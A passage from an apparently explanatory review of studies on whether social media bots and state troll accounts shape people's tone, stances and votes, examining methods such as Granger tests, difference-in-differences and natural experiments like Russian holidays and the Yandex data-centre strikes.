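| Rizoiu and colleagues | Twitter, US presidential debate, 2016 | 1.2% of users | Influence through retweets | Average bot 2.5 times as influential | Users with low bot scores |
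| Stella and colleagues | Twitter, Catalan referendum, 2017 | 23.6% of posts | Sentiment of messages | Bots' tone towards people matched people's own | Messages between people |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Twitter, contentious political events | Larger than the share of verified media accounts | Visibility | Bots above ordinary users, below verified accounts | Both groups |
| Aldayel and Magdy | Twitter, seven topics, 2016 to 2019 | At most 13% of the most predictive accounts | Stance | Weak, but stronger for bots that users followed | Human accounts with over 10,000 followers |
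| *When negativity is the fuel* | Twitter, Spanish lockdown, 2020 | 15% of accounts | Polarisation index | 0.765 for bots, 0.761 for others | Other accounts |
| Bulat and Hilbert | Twitter, US Democratic debate, 2019 | Average bot score of 0.045 | Predictability of emotions | More complex and less predictable with more bots | Stretches of tweets with lower bot scores |
| Ng and Carley | Twitter, seven events | About 20% of users | Wording and contacts | Bots more abusive | Other users |
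| Bal and Pacheco | Twitter, Brazilian politics, 2018 to 2022 | No overall figure | Daily sentiment | Flatter for bots at two cut-offs, spikier at a third | Accounts below the cut-off |

### Why the bot shares differ

Estimates of the share of bots vary widely, even for the same election. Rizoiu and colleagues flagged 1.2% of users as bots in the 2016 election, while two other studies they cite estimated about 15% and more than 10%. All three used an earlier version of Botometer, but the other two set the cut-off at 0.5. Rizoiu and colleagues set it at 0.6 because they had found several humans among 100 accounts that scored above 0.5.

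The choice of users also mattered. The researchers who reported 15% sampled the most active accounts, and heavy activity raises a bot score. Rizoiu and colleagues scored everyone who used one of eight hashtags during a two-hour period, when many ordinary viewers were probably tweeting about the debate.

The gap is even wider for 2020. Ng and Carley, using a detector called BotHunter, put the share of bots at 43% for the American election. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) reports that Botometer flagged only 2.8% of accounts that shared links to videos during arguments about election fraud. The two groups of users differ, but it would be surprising if bots were fifteen times as common in general election talk as among people spreading videos about fraud. Much of the gap probably comes from the detectors.

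Ng and Carley advise treating a bot share above 20% as a sign that bot operators have become interested in a topic. But if a detector mistakes angry people for bots, the measured share during an election could exceed 20% without any extra bots.

The share of bots may still differ between topics, even when it is measured in the same way. Aldayel and Magdy used one detector and one cut-off throughout, and found that bots were only 2% or 3% of the predictive accounts for Brexit and immigration, a far smaller share than for atheism. Many of the bots that predicted opposition to atheism posted religious messages, which are easy to automate and have a large audience, and such bots are unlikely to post about Brexit.

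Researchers also differ in what they count as a bot's own language, which adds to the confusion. A bot that mostly retweets angry people will look angry if its retweets count. Ng and Carley left out retweets to check this for the two films in their data, and most of the differences between bots and people remained. The check would be more useful for politics, where angry retweets are probably more common.

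### Repeating the work on X

Since Twitter, now X, closed off its data, researchers have often relied on older tweets. Bal and Pacheco analysed only tweets from before July 2022, and Bulat and Hilbert used tweets from 2019. Ng and Carley also worked with data from an old version of Twitter's service. These papers are recent, but the bots they studied mostly predate the chatbots that can now write a different, fluent reply to every comment. Bulat and Hilbert describe their data as featuring "earlier-generation bots".

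Old tweet collections are still useful. Bal and Pacheco matched tweets from an earlier project with existing bot scores, so they could test three cut-offs without requesting data from X. Others could do the same with the Catalan or Spanish tweets if the original researchers kept them, but nobody can recover the profile of an account that has since disappeared.

Research on X has continued. Ichikawa and colleagues were able to search posts from 2024 and 2025 for copied text without Botometer, but this method would miss bots that write something new each time.

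The comparison with prominent accounts would also need a new design. X now sells verification badges, so a badge no longer identifies a well-known person or organisation. Researchers could use follower counts instead, as Aldayel and Magdy did, but bots can inflate them. Aldayel and Magdy found that many of the bots that helped to predict people's stances were of the type that customers buy to increase their follower counts.

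## Studies that follow users and conversations over time

Some researchers have followed conversations minute by minute, or the same people for weeks or months, to find out whether the bots or the angry people came first. They mainly use the Granger test for conversations and difference-in-differences for people.

### Predicting one series from another

A Granger test checks whether past values of one time series help predict another. The economist Clive Granger introduced it in 1969. Suppose a researcher counts the comments that appear every ten minutes under the post about the street closure.

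| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments by bots | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Comments by people | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The number of comments people wrote in one interval was a poor predictor of how many they wrote in the next. Intervals with 15 comments were followed twice by 15 comments and twice by 10. People wrote 15 comments after every interval with 5 bot comments and 10 after every interval with none, so the number of bot comments predicted the next human count exactly.

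Real counts are never this neat, so the researcher fits two regressions. One predicts people's comments from their own earlier counts, and the other also uses the bots' earlier counts. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / p] / [S₂ / (n − k)]

Here S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared prediction errors without and with the bots' counts, p is the number of bot counts added, n is the number of intervals and k is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. Suppose that over 100 intervals, adding one earlier bot count reduces the squared errors from 500 to 400. The larger regression has three coefficients (a constant and one for each of two earlier counts), so F is 100 / (400 / 97), or about 24. If earlier bot counts had no predictive value, F would exceed 4 only about one time in 20.

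Researchers then write that the bots "Granger-cause" the comments, which sounds like a stronger claim than it is. The test does add something to a correlation, though, because researchers can run it separately from bots to people and from people to bots, whereas a correlation is the same in both directions.

In a 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues studied tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement. They found four topics with sudden bursts of tweets between 18 November and 10 December 2019, counted the tweets by bots and by people in five-minute intervals, and tested lags of 30 or 35 minutes. The number of bot tweets predicted the number of human tweets in all four bursts, and the reverse was true in three. In three bursts, the tone of the bots' tweets also predicted the tone of people's tweets.

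The journal version, *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), came out in November 2024. It uses a different method and reports partly different results. The method, vector error correction models, suits series that drift up and down together. Suppose people usually write two tweets for every bot tweet, but bots write 50 and people write only 60. People have then written 40 fewer tweets than the usual ratio implies, and the model estimates which side moves to close the gap. The researchers also controlled for retweets of 11 news outlets, because they thought news reports prompt both activists and bots to post.

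| Bursts in which | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' volume predicted people's volume | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| People's volume predicted bots' volume | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Bots' tone predicted people's tone | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| People's tone predicted bots' tone | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The journal version mostly kept the preprint's result for volume but reversed its result for tone. The preprint concluded that bots have an immediate effect on the sentiment of people exposed to them, while the journal version concludes that people drove the sentiment. The journal version both changed the model and added the news control, so it is unclear which change mattered. Because the finding about tone depends on the method, it is not robust enough to support a claim in either direction.

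The abstract of the journal version states that bots affected people more than the reverse during active discussions, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the four bursts. In the burst about a protest at a football game, neither side's volume predicted the other's. The researchers' rule was to interpret such results as bots and people driving the conversation together, but a failure to find prediction in either direction is not evidence that they influenced each other.

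*Social bots as agenda-builders* (2026), a study of Ohio's 2022 midterm elections by Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, was more informative because it tested both directions. The researchers collected 935,021 tweets from May to November 2022. The tweets came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public who used election keywords, and 2,064 accounts that the detector Tweetbotornot flagged as bots at a cut-off of 0.5. The researchers sorted the tweets into 17 issues using keyword lists and scored their tone with a word-counting program.

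The bots' tone predicted the tone of the campaigns' later tweets, and the link was about twice as strong for negative tone as for positive tone. How much the bots discussed an issue was a weaker predictor of how much others discussed it. It predicted the campaigns' discussion of four of the 17 issues, and the press's and the public's discussion of one issue each. The public's discussion predicted the bots' discussion of eight issues.

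With this many tests, some links will appear by chance. The study found six links in 51 tests of whether bots led other groups, covering three groups on 17 issues. If the researchers counted every result below the usual 5% level, two or three of those six links could be accidental. The study also found eight links in 17 tests of whether the public led the bots, where chance would produce about one at the same level. The evidence that bots followed the public on issues is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led anyone.

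The researchers described their results with varying caution. On a University of Florida page, *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, they called the bots' impact "moderate". In an interview for *Study: How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (Donaldson, 2026), Arceneaux said that bots drove negative tone or the prominence of issues "across every permutation that we analyzed", and that they had to some extent "elbowed" campaigns into discussing subjects. The claim about every permutation is hard to reconcile with the finding that newspapers' tweets had almost no link with the bots'. Bots may have influenced the campaigns, as Arceneaux suggests, but the test results could also mean that both reacted to the same attack on a candidate, with bots reposting it within seconds and the candidate's staff taking a few hours to agree on an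 angry reply.

The Ohio data also show what campaign staff chose to write for tactical reasons, not what voters thought. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread the stories. Search data are useful because they include readers who never comment, but a person who searches for a story may believe it, doubt it or just be curious.

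### Comparing changes in two groups

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. Suppose a program scores the tone of tweets from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). People who replied to a bot averaged 0.10 in the month before replying and 0.02 in the month after. People who did not reply went from 0.12 to 0.09. Tone fell by 0.08 in the exposed group and 0.03 in the unexposed group, so the estimated effect of replying to a bot is −0.05.

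Researchers usually get the same number from a regression:

Y = α + β₁ × Exposed + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Exposed × After) + error

In this formula, "Exposed" is 1 for people in the exposed group and "After" is 1 for days after the contact; otherwise, each is 0. β₁ is the difference between the groups at the start, and β₂ is the change they share, such as from a month of gloomy news about the climate. β₃ is the remaining change in the exposed group, which is the estimated effect of the bots. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without the bots, an assumption known as parallel trends.

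Li and colleagues applied this method to 303 people who had replied to or quoted accounts flagged as bots during the Extinction Rebellion protests. They compared this group with 184 people who had tweeted about the protests without any direct contact with a bot, chosen for their similar profiles, such as their numbers of followers and tweets. The comparison covered 30 days before and after the first contact.

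The exposed group's tone became more negative relative to the comparison group's. People posted about one extra tweet for every two contacts with accounts that resembled known political bots. They tweeted less after contact with other kinds of bots, such as spam accounts.

Support for the protests didn't change measurably. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 score each person's support from their tweets, and its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average judgement of two human coders. Among the exposed people, the distribution of support was much the same before and after the contact (p = 0.86). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would appear 86% of the time. About 7% of the exposed people switched sides, compared with 6% of the comparison group.

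A high p-value doesn't prove that there was no effect. With groups this small, the one-point gap in switching sides has a margin of error of about four and a half points. Contact with a bot could therefore make about one person in 20 switch sides, or none. The scores also measure the support people expressed in tweets, which may differ from what they believed.

The finding about tone depends on the parallel trends assumption, which has weak support here. The researchers tested whether the groups had been changing at different rates before the contact. The p-value for the number of tweets was a reassuring 0.967, but for tone it was 0.076, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They counted this as a pass. However, a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference, and 0.076 is a hint that the exposed group's tone was already changing differently.

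People choose whether to reply to a bot, and the tone of those who do may already have been getting worse. Someone in a good mood may scroll past a provocative tweet that they would answer after a week of arguments about blocked roads. A better comparison group would be people who replied to equally provocative tweets by humans on the same day. The profile counts used for matching are a poor guide to a person's temper, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. They did adjust for the topic, the tone of the exchange and the person's location, and they report similar results with other ways of matching.

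It's also unclear how many of the flagged accounts were bots. The researchers flagged an account only if Botometer, at a cut-off of 0.65, and at least one of their own classifiers agreed. Requiring agreement should reduce the number of people flagged by mistake, yet the researchers flagged 44,121 of 93,499 accounts, or 47% (they report 48%). The dataset contained 122,130 users, so the share would still be 36% if all the others were human. If many of the flagged accounts belonged to busy activists, the study partly measures what happens after people argue with them.

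Li and colleagues conclude that one contact with a bot has a small effect, but that the volume of bot messages makes the total effect "profound". The study did not measure a total effect, since it compared people before and after their first contact. The researchers also argue that earlier contacts with bots would not distort this comparison, because the effects seem to be short-lived. If the effects do fade quickly, they would not simply add up over many contacts.

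### Exposure through other people's accounts

In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, the same group partly avoided the problem of self-selection by measuring how many links a person's contacts had with bots, rather than whether the person had chosen to engage with one. The researchers mapped who retweeted or quoted whom on Twitter on 7 and 8 June 2020, at the height of the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd. They made similar maps for two days in early May and two in early September.

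For 3,291 people who were active in all three periods, they calculated the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a person's contacts who are also linked to each other:

C = 2e / [k(k − 1)]

Here k is the number of human contacts a person has and e is the number of links among those contacts. Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs, so three links give a C of 0.5. The researchers then used ordinary regression to estimate how the change in C from June to September varied with the number of links between a person's contacts and bots in June.

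| Regression | Coefficient for links with bots | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Links with bots only | −0.282 | 0.030 |
| Adding clustering before the protests | −0.028 | 0.017 |
| Adding account age, activity and follower ratio | −0.040 | 0.018 |
| Adding support for Black Lives Matter | −0.028 | 0.018 |

Links to bots alone account for only 2.6% of the variation in how people's networks changed. Adding how closely knit each network was in May raises this to 68% and reduces the coefficient for bots by nine tenths. The remaining coefficient is about as large as its margin of error and is significant at the usual level in only one of the three adjusted regressions.

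A fifth regression lets the link with bots differ between supporters, defined as people whose support before the peak was above the median, and everyone else. For non-supporters, the coefficient is 0.154, which means that the contacts of people with more bots around them became *more* closely connected. For supporters, adding the interaction term of −0.216 gives about −0.06. The researchers describe the coefficient for bots as negative in every version, but in their own table it is positive in this one.

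The difference between supporters and others is statistically clear in this regression, and remains so with stricter bot cut-offs and when the researchers allow for overlap between people's networks. It is not clear in two other analyses. When the researchers counted only retweets about Black Lives Matter in September, 714 people remained and the interaction shrank to −0.038 (standard error 0.044). In a parallel analysis of 642 communities, it was −0.44 (standard error 0.31). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the researchers write that the first check left their results "substantively unchanged" and that the second shows the same pattern.

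For many people, the "loss" that the study treats as erosion may be a smaller increase in clustering. Average clustering among the people who remained rose from 0.055 in June to 0.112 in September, so the typical network became more closely knit. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because the June map includes only tweets about the protests, while the September map includes tweets on any subject.

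Someone who retweeted a hundred strangers in June will have many contacts with links to bots, and those strangers may have had little reason to stay connected in September. It is therefore important to control for the number of a person's contacts. The methods section lists this control, but the published regression tables do not include it. Labelling errors could matter too. The researchers flagged 55% of the accounts in the core of the June network as bots and left them out when measuring ties between people, so any real activists among them were missing from the human network, and contact with them was counted as exposure to bots.

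The design supports the modest claim that people with more bots near them in June had slightly different networks in September. Parts of the article describe this as an association. But the title says that bots "weaken" cohesion, and the discussion explains this by saying that bots introduce noise that makes contact between people less rewarding. The researchers did not measure how rewarding people found their contacts.

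*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva, 2026) also examines exposure through contacts. The election was largely a contest over whether Moldova should move closer to the European Union or to Russia. The researchers used a language model to label each post's stance towards each, then checked whether people on X were more likely to express a stance after accounts they had previously retweeted had expressed it.

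The difficulty is that people retweet accounts they agree with. A supporter of EU membership might retweet President Maia Sandu in August and write a pro-European tweet in October, which she would have written anyway. Piras and colleagues tried to correct for this by using text as a trace of hidden preferences:

1. They converted each tweet, and the earlier tweets of the accounts its author had retweeted, into lists of numbers that represent their content and emotion.
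2. They treated tweets with similar numbers as comparable.
3. They trained one model on tweets by exposed users and another on tweets by unexposed users, each to predict whether a tweet would express the stance.
4. They applied each model to the other group's tweets and averaged the differences between the two predictions.

Exposure raised the estimated probability of expressing a pro-Russian stance by 52 percentage points, an anti-European stance by 25, an anti-Russian stance by 25, and a pro-European stance by 22.

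These estimates come from 1,317 tweets, of which only 21 counted as exposed to pro-Russian posts. The article gives the pro-Russian estimate as 0.517 ± 0.0002, but the ± 0.0002 covers only the variation across ten runs with different random starting points. With 21 tweets, the sampling error alone would be around 11 points. Piras and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because of the small number of tweets.

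In all four estimates, the numbers used to find comparable tweets also include the content of the tweet whose stance the researchers want to explain. This adjusts for what a tweet says while estimating whether exposure changed what it says, so the remaining difference is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't list this problem among its limitations, though it warns that its method can't fully remove the influence of hidden preferences and that a wrong model could overstate or understate the effect.

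The study provides even less evidence about bots, because Piras and colleagues did not label any account as automated. The most connected accounts in their retweet network included those of Sandu, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, journalists, news outlets and a satirist who mocks Vladimir Putin. The researchers state that rapid retweeting is not evidence of inauthentic coordination. About three quarters of the posts on X were in English and only 7% in Romanian, so many of the people in the data were probably not Moldovan voters. If the estimates are right, people repeat the stances of accounts they already choose to share, so a bot that nobody retweets would not have this effect.

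### What time order rules out

A bot that arrives after the anger can't have started it, as with the insults on Reddit. A Granger test can also count against the idea that bots only follow people, if bots' past activity predicts people's comments but not the reverse. A null result is weaker evidence, because a test with a half-hour lag may miss an effect that takes two minutes.

Time order cannot rule out a common cause that reaches bots sooner than people. Suppose, in the invented street closure example, that a local news site publishes an alert about the closure in the ten minutes before the count begins, and further alerts in intervals 1, 4, 5 and 7. Bots repost each alert within seconds, which produces their 5 comments in the same interval. People see the alerts on their phones and write 5 extra comments ten minutes later, without reading anything the bots wrote.

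The counts are the same as those in the table, and the bots' past activity still predicts people's comments perfectly. In a longer series with alerts at irregular times, people's past comments would not predict bot activity, because they contain no information about when the next alert will come. The researcher would find that bots lead and people follow, the same result that real influence would produce.

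Daily routines can create a similar delay. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022) used Granger tests with lags of up to 12 hours on tweets about the war in Ukraine, and corrected for the large number of tests. Activity by self-declared bots predicted more words expressing anxiety, most strongly after seven hours. That is a long time to react to a tweet, but it is also the time difference between Berlin and Chicago, so bots that post when Europe is busy could predict what Americans write later in the day. The study also used the F statistic to measure how "influential" each type of bot was, although F only measures how much a series improves a prediction relative to the remaining error.

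*Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) tests whether Russian trolls' activity during the 2016 American election helped to forecast retweeting by supporters of Trump and Clinton. The researchers explain that Twitter is only one part of a larger social system, so any causal link holds only relative to the data they analysed, which leave out events such as television debates.

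Adding the news to the regression would solve the problem if researchers could measure it perfectly. Li and colleagues' count of retweets of news outlets is a reasonable attempt, but it misses live video from a protest or messages in a group chat. Fast bots may actually track events better than such a control does. Suppose that the size of the news varies with a variance of 1, and that people's comments follow it after a delay. Bot activity equals the news plus random noise with a variance of 0.25, and the researcher's count of news retweets equals the news plus noise with a variance of 1. If the noise in each is independent, a regression that uses both to predict people's comments will give them these weights:

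bots: (1 / 0.25) / (1 + 1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 4 / 6 = 0.67

news retweets: (1 / 1) / (1 + 1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 1 / 6 = 0.17

The bots get four times the weight of the news, even though they influence nobody. Their weight falls to zero only if the researcher's measure of the news has no noise.

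## Evidence from outside events and linked surveys

Bots that react quickly to the news can seem to lead a discussion, because the news also moves the people who comment. To get around this, researchers look for natural experiments, such as days when bots went quiet for a reason unrelated to the news. People's comments should change on those days if bots influence them, but not if bots only react to the same events.

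In the invented street closure example, the bots' server might break down on ten random afternoons. Bots then write 10 comments an afternoon instead of 50, and people write 90 angry comments instead of 100. Dividing the change in people's comments by the change in bots' comments gives the effect of one bot comment:

(90 − 100) / (10 − 50) = 0.25

Each bot comment therefore provokes an average of 0.25 angry comments. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. They call the change in bot activity the "first stage" and the change in people's behaviour the "reduced form".

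The estimate is valid only if the outage clearly reduces bot activity and its timing is unrelated to how angry people are. The outage must also affect people only through the bots (the exclusion restriction). If the same power cut takes a local news site offline, people may write fewer angry comments because they haven't heard about the closure, and the estimate will wrongly count that drop as an effect of reduced bot activity.

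Platforms also create natural experiments when they change a rule for everyone. In 2022 Weibo began to show where users were posting from. According to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025), this deepened existing regional divisions. The false posts in Wan and colleagues' Weibo data date from 2018 to 2024, so some of the polarisation in the later threads may come from this change.

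### The bots that seemed to go silent

Over four days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company best known for its search engine. A chart that seemed to show Russian bots had stopped posting soon spread online. President Zelenskyy said fewer bots were promoting pro-Kremlin hate (Allnutt, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*).

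Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis for the German research organisation CeMAS, traces the chart to Cloudflare, a company that detects and blocks automated visits to websites. It shows requests from a block of internet addresses registered to Yandex, which fell almost to zero on 11 October. The requests came from "verified bots", which are programs with known operators, such as search engines' web crawlers. *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), from the newsletter America 2.0, found that the curve closely tracks the activity of Yandex's own search crawler. Because the chart did not count social media accounts, it does not show that the strikes shut down a social bot operator's servers, which would have made them a useful natural experiment.

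Holnburger points out that Cloudflare can hardly detect social bots, because they imitate people, and that it can only analyse traffic to sites that use its services.

Experts told Combs (2026), for *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, that people had seen what they wanted to see in the data. A month later, the Ukrainian group CAT-UA found some evidence of a dip. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that on 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted two of the data centres, pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of the five topics the group tracked.

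This is weak evidence that the strikes silenced bots. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, independently of the others, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten. Topics tend to move together, which makes such a result more likely. 11 October was also a Sunday, and most of the pro-government accounts that Sokolova studied on VKontakte post less at weekends. Some accounts may also have switched to writing about the strikes.

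A valid version of the claim would need:

- a list of accounts that researchers had labelled before the strikes
- hourly counts of those accounts' posts, compared with the same weekdays in earlier weeks
- evidence that the operators relied on the damaged data centres
- a comparison group of similar accounts whose operators used other servers
- an outcome that the strikes could not affect directly, such as what Germans wrote about German pensions

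The last item matters because the strikes also disrupted payments and cloud services, so ordinary Russians may have posted less too. Even if researchers confirmed a fall in bot activity, they would still have to find out whether other people then wrote or believed anything different to learn about the bots' influence.

The platforms have most of the data needed for such a study. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to access some of it, but Holnburger writes that the application process is slow and that platforms often reject applications.

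Operators can also move to other servers. The Tom's Hardware article *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex* reports that automated attacks shifted to other cloud hosts after the strikes. That traffic consists of attacks on websites, so it measures social bots no better than the viral chart does. But it shows how an outage can fail as a natural experiment, since the activity may continue from elsewhere.

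### Russian holidays and American betting odds

In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) used Russian holidays as a break in the accounts' own activity. The accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation whose employees posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 election. People ran most of these accounts, so they were mainly trolls rather than social bots. The design depends on this, because automated accounts can keep posting through holidays.

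The data came from Twitter, which in October 2018 published 2.9 million tweets in English by 3,841 accounts it had linked to the agency. The researchers counted the tweets sent each day during the agency's day shift, from 9 am to 9 pm Russian time. They compared ordinary days with seven Russian public holidays a year, including Orthodox Christmas and Victory Day, after adjusting for the day of the week, the month and the year. They left out New Year's Day because Americans celebrate it too.

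The accounts tweeted 35% less on the holidays according to the researchers' headline figure, and 41% less in their main regression. They did not slow down in the days before the holidays. An early version of the study misdated Defender of the Fatherland Day as 25 February instead of 23 February. Correcting the date strengthened the effect, as expected if the holidays were the reason for the drop.

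Three later batches of suspected Russian accounts, which sent about a fifth of the tweets, showed no holiday effect. Twitter had not specifically attributed these accounts to the agency, so their operators may have worked different hours.

Almond and colleagues then looked at betting on the 2016 election. If a bet that pays one dollar costs 52 cents, the price can be read as a chance of winning of about 52%. On 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Republicans' chance on the PredictIt market was about one percentage point lower than on nearby days, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher. The odds on a smaller market in Iowa moved similarly. American holidays had no such effect. Only American citizens could bet on PredictIt, so the shift is unlikely to come from Russian bettors taking the day off.

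The researchers mention that scaling up the result would suggest the odds would have moved about three points if all the trolling had stopped. But they decline to treat this as an instrumental-variables estimate, because the exclusion restriction probably fails. The agency also posted on Facebook and Instagram, and Twitter may have missed some of its accounts. A calculation based only on the accounts Twitter caught would attribute to them the effects of everything else that stopped on a holiday. That could include hacking, since the security company FireEye reported in 2015 that a suspected Russian state hacking group seemed to pause on Russian holidays.

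The link between holidays and trolling is convincing. The link between holidays and the odds is less so, because it rests on 15 days and important American news fell on some of them. In 2016, International Women's Day fell on the day of the Michigan primary, and Russia Day fell on the day of the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. With so few holidays, such coincidences may not cancel out.

Lost votes are also an unlikely explanation for the brief dip in Donald Trump's betting odds when the trolls went quiet on Victory Day, because votes won over months would not disappear for a day and come back on 10 May. The dip makes more sense if the trolls affected the traders' mood or their impression of how the campaign was going. Betting odds are therefore closer to a measure of what people think the majority will do than of what voters believe.

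The Hedonometer, an index of how happy the words in English-language tweets are, did not change on Russian holidays, and neither did stock prices or the betting odds for the 2020 election. The 2020 election test covered only eight holidays, very early in the campaign. The 2020 working paper, *Russian Holidays Predict Troll Activity 2015-2017*, called the earlier betting result "suggestive evidence", while the 2022 article calls it consistent with successful Russian interference. The working paper's description is a better fit for a result based on 15 holidays.

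### What Twitter users saw and how they voted

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied individual voters. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 Americans three times between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. All had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The researchers collected everything posted in the previous eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion tweets, and looked for tweets from accounts that Twitter later identified as part of foreign influence campaigns. People ran most of the Russian accounts, so the study provides evidence about a coordinated campaign but little about automation.

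Just 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most of the tweets reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 tweets a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median for Russian accounts was zero. At those rates, a Russian holiday would have removed one or two of these roughly 145 daily tweets from the average feed and none from the typical feed. This makes it harder to believe that the trolls' absence from Twitter moved betting odds within a day.

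To see whether exposure was linked to changes of opinion, the researchers used regressions of this form:

attitude in October − attitude in April = α + β × log(exposures + 1) + error

Subtracting the earlier attitude removes stable differences between people, such as lifelong loyalty to a party. The attitudes included positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and how far apart people thought the two candidates were. None of the analyses found a meaningful link between exposure and attitudes, polarisation or votes. Two estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that exposure increased polarisation.

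The study was observational, and Eady and colleagues stress that they can't be confident their estimates are causal. An earlier study by Bail and colleagues also found no substantial effect of interacting with the agency's accounts, but it took place in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of them.

### Small and indirect effects

A study that finds no link may have missed a small one. Eady and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. The tests ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 attitude measures, but this limit is loose. The researchers cite field experiments in which targeted political advertisements shifted people's positions by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the Russian tweets could have been several times as effective as those advertisements without exceeding the limit.

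The interval for voting is narrower, but still too wide to show whether exposure changed the result in the closest states. The researchers estimated that exposure reduced the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. They compare this with his lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they describe as his narrowest win, although Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer. But their measure counts people who switched between Clinton and Trump, and each switch changes the lead by two votes. A net switch of 0.78% of voters would change the lead by about 1.6 points, about twice his lead in Wisconsin.

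There is no sign that this happened. The estimate points towards Clinton, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for her anyway. But the interval alone doesn't exclude an effect large enough to matter in a very close state.

The researchers measured exposure by the tweets that could have appeared in a person's feed, without knowing which ones the person read. This kind of measurement error usually makes a link look weaker than it is. The study also covers only Twitter, although about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook in 2016.

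Indirect effects are a bigger problem, because comparing exposed and unexposed people misses any effect that reaches both groups. Almond and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report that Donald Trump's sons Eric and Donald Jr. and his adviser Kellyanne Conway had all posted information from a likely Russian troll account. A voter who heard the same story on television would count as unexposed in a study of Twitter feeds. The holiday study could detect such effects because it compares days for the whole country, but its sample is small and its measure of opinion is less direct.

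Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. People who never saw a Russian tweet could still distrust an election because they believe Russian accounts decided it. A comparison based on people's Twitter feeds would not capture this effect, because the belief spread through the news.

These objections mean that small or indirect effects are possible, but they are not evidence that such effects occurred. The study is still strong evidence that the Russian accounts on Twitter did not change the minds of large numbers of people who saw their tweets.

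### A bot that comments openly

The Weibo study of CommentRobot tests an actual bot, which Weibo runs openly. Users can ask the chatbot for a comment by mentioning it in a post, and it also comments on some posts uninvited. Some of its early replies were terrible. *Weibo introduces an AI 'Comment Robot' to boost engagement* (Global Voices, 2024) reports that when a user wrote that they would be lying in their grave by the time the bot saw their post, it replied "Good good good." By June 2025 the bot had more than 1.7 million followers, according to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025).

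Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025), in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, studied a bot that had the capacity to answer only about 40% of requests for comments. This let them compare posts that received a bot comment with posts whose users had requested one but not received it. INFORMS reports in *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) that they analysed over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

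The bot favoured less active users and answered simple requests for a comment more often than questions. The researchers adjusted for differences like these. They also repeated the analysis using only posts where the bot had commented first, which makes it less likely that the bot was following popular posts, and found similar results.

The researchers then looked for an outside reason why some posts got no answer. When many people called the bot within the same minute, each was slightly less likely to get a reply. Using this as an instrument gave an estimate of about 17 times as many comments, far above the 23% increase in the main analysis.

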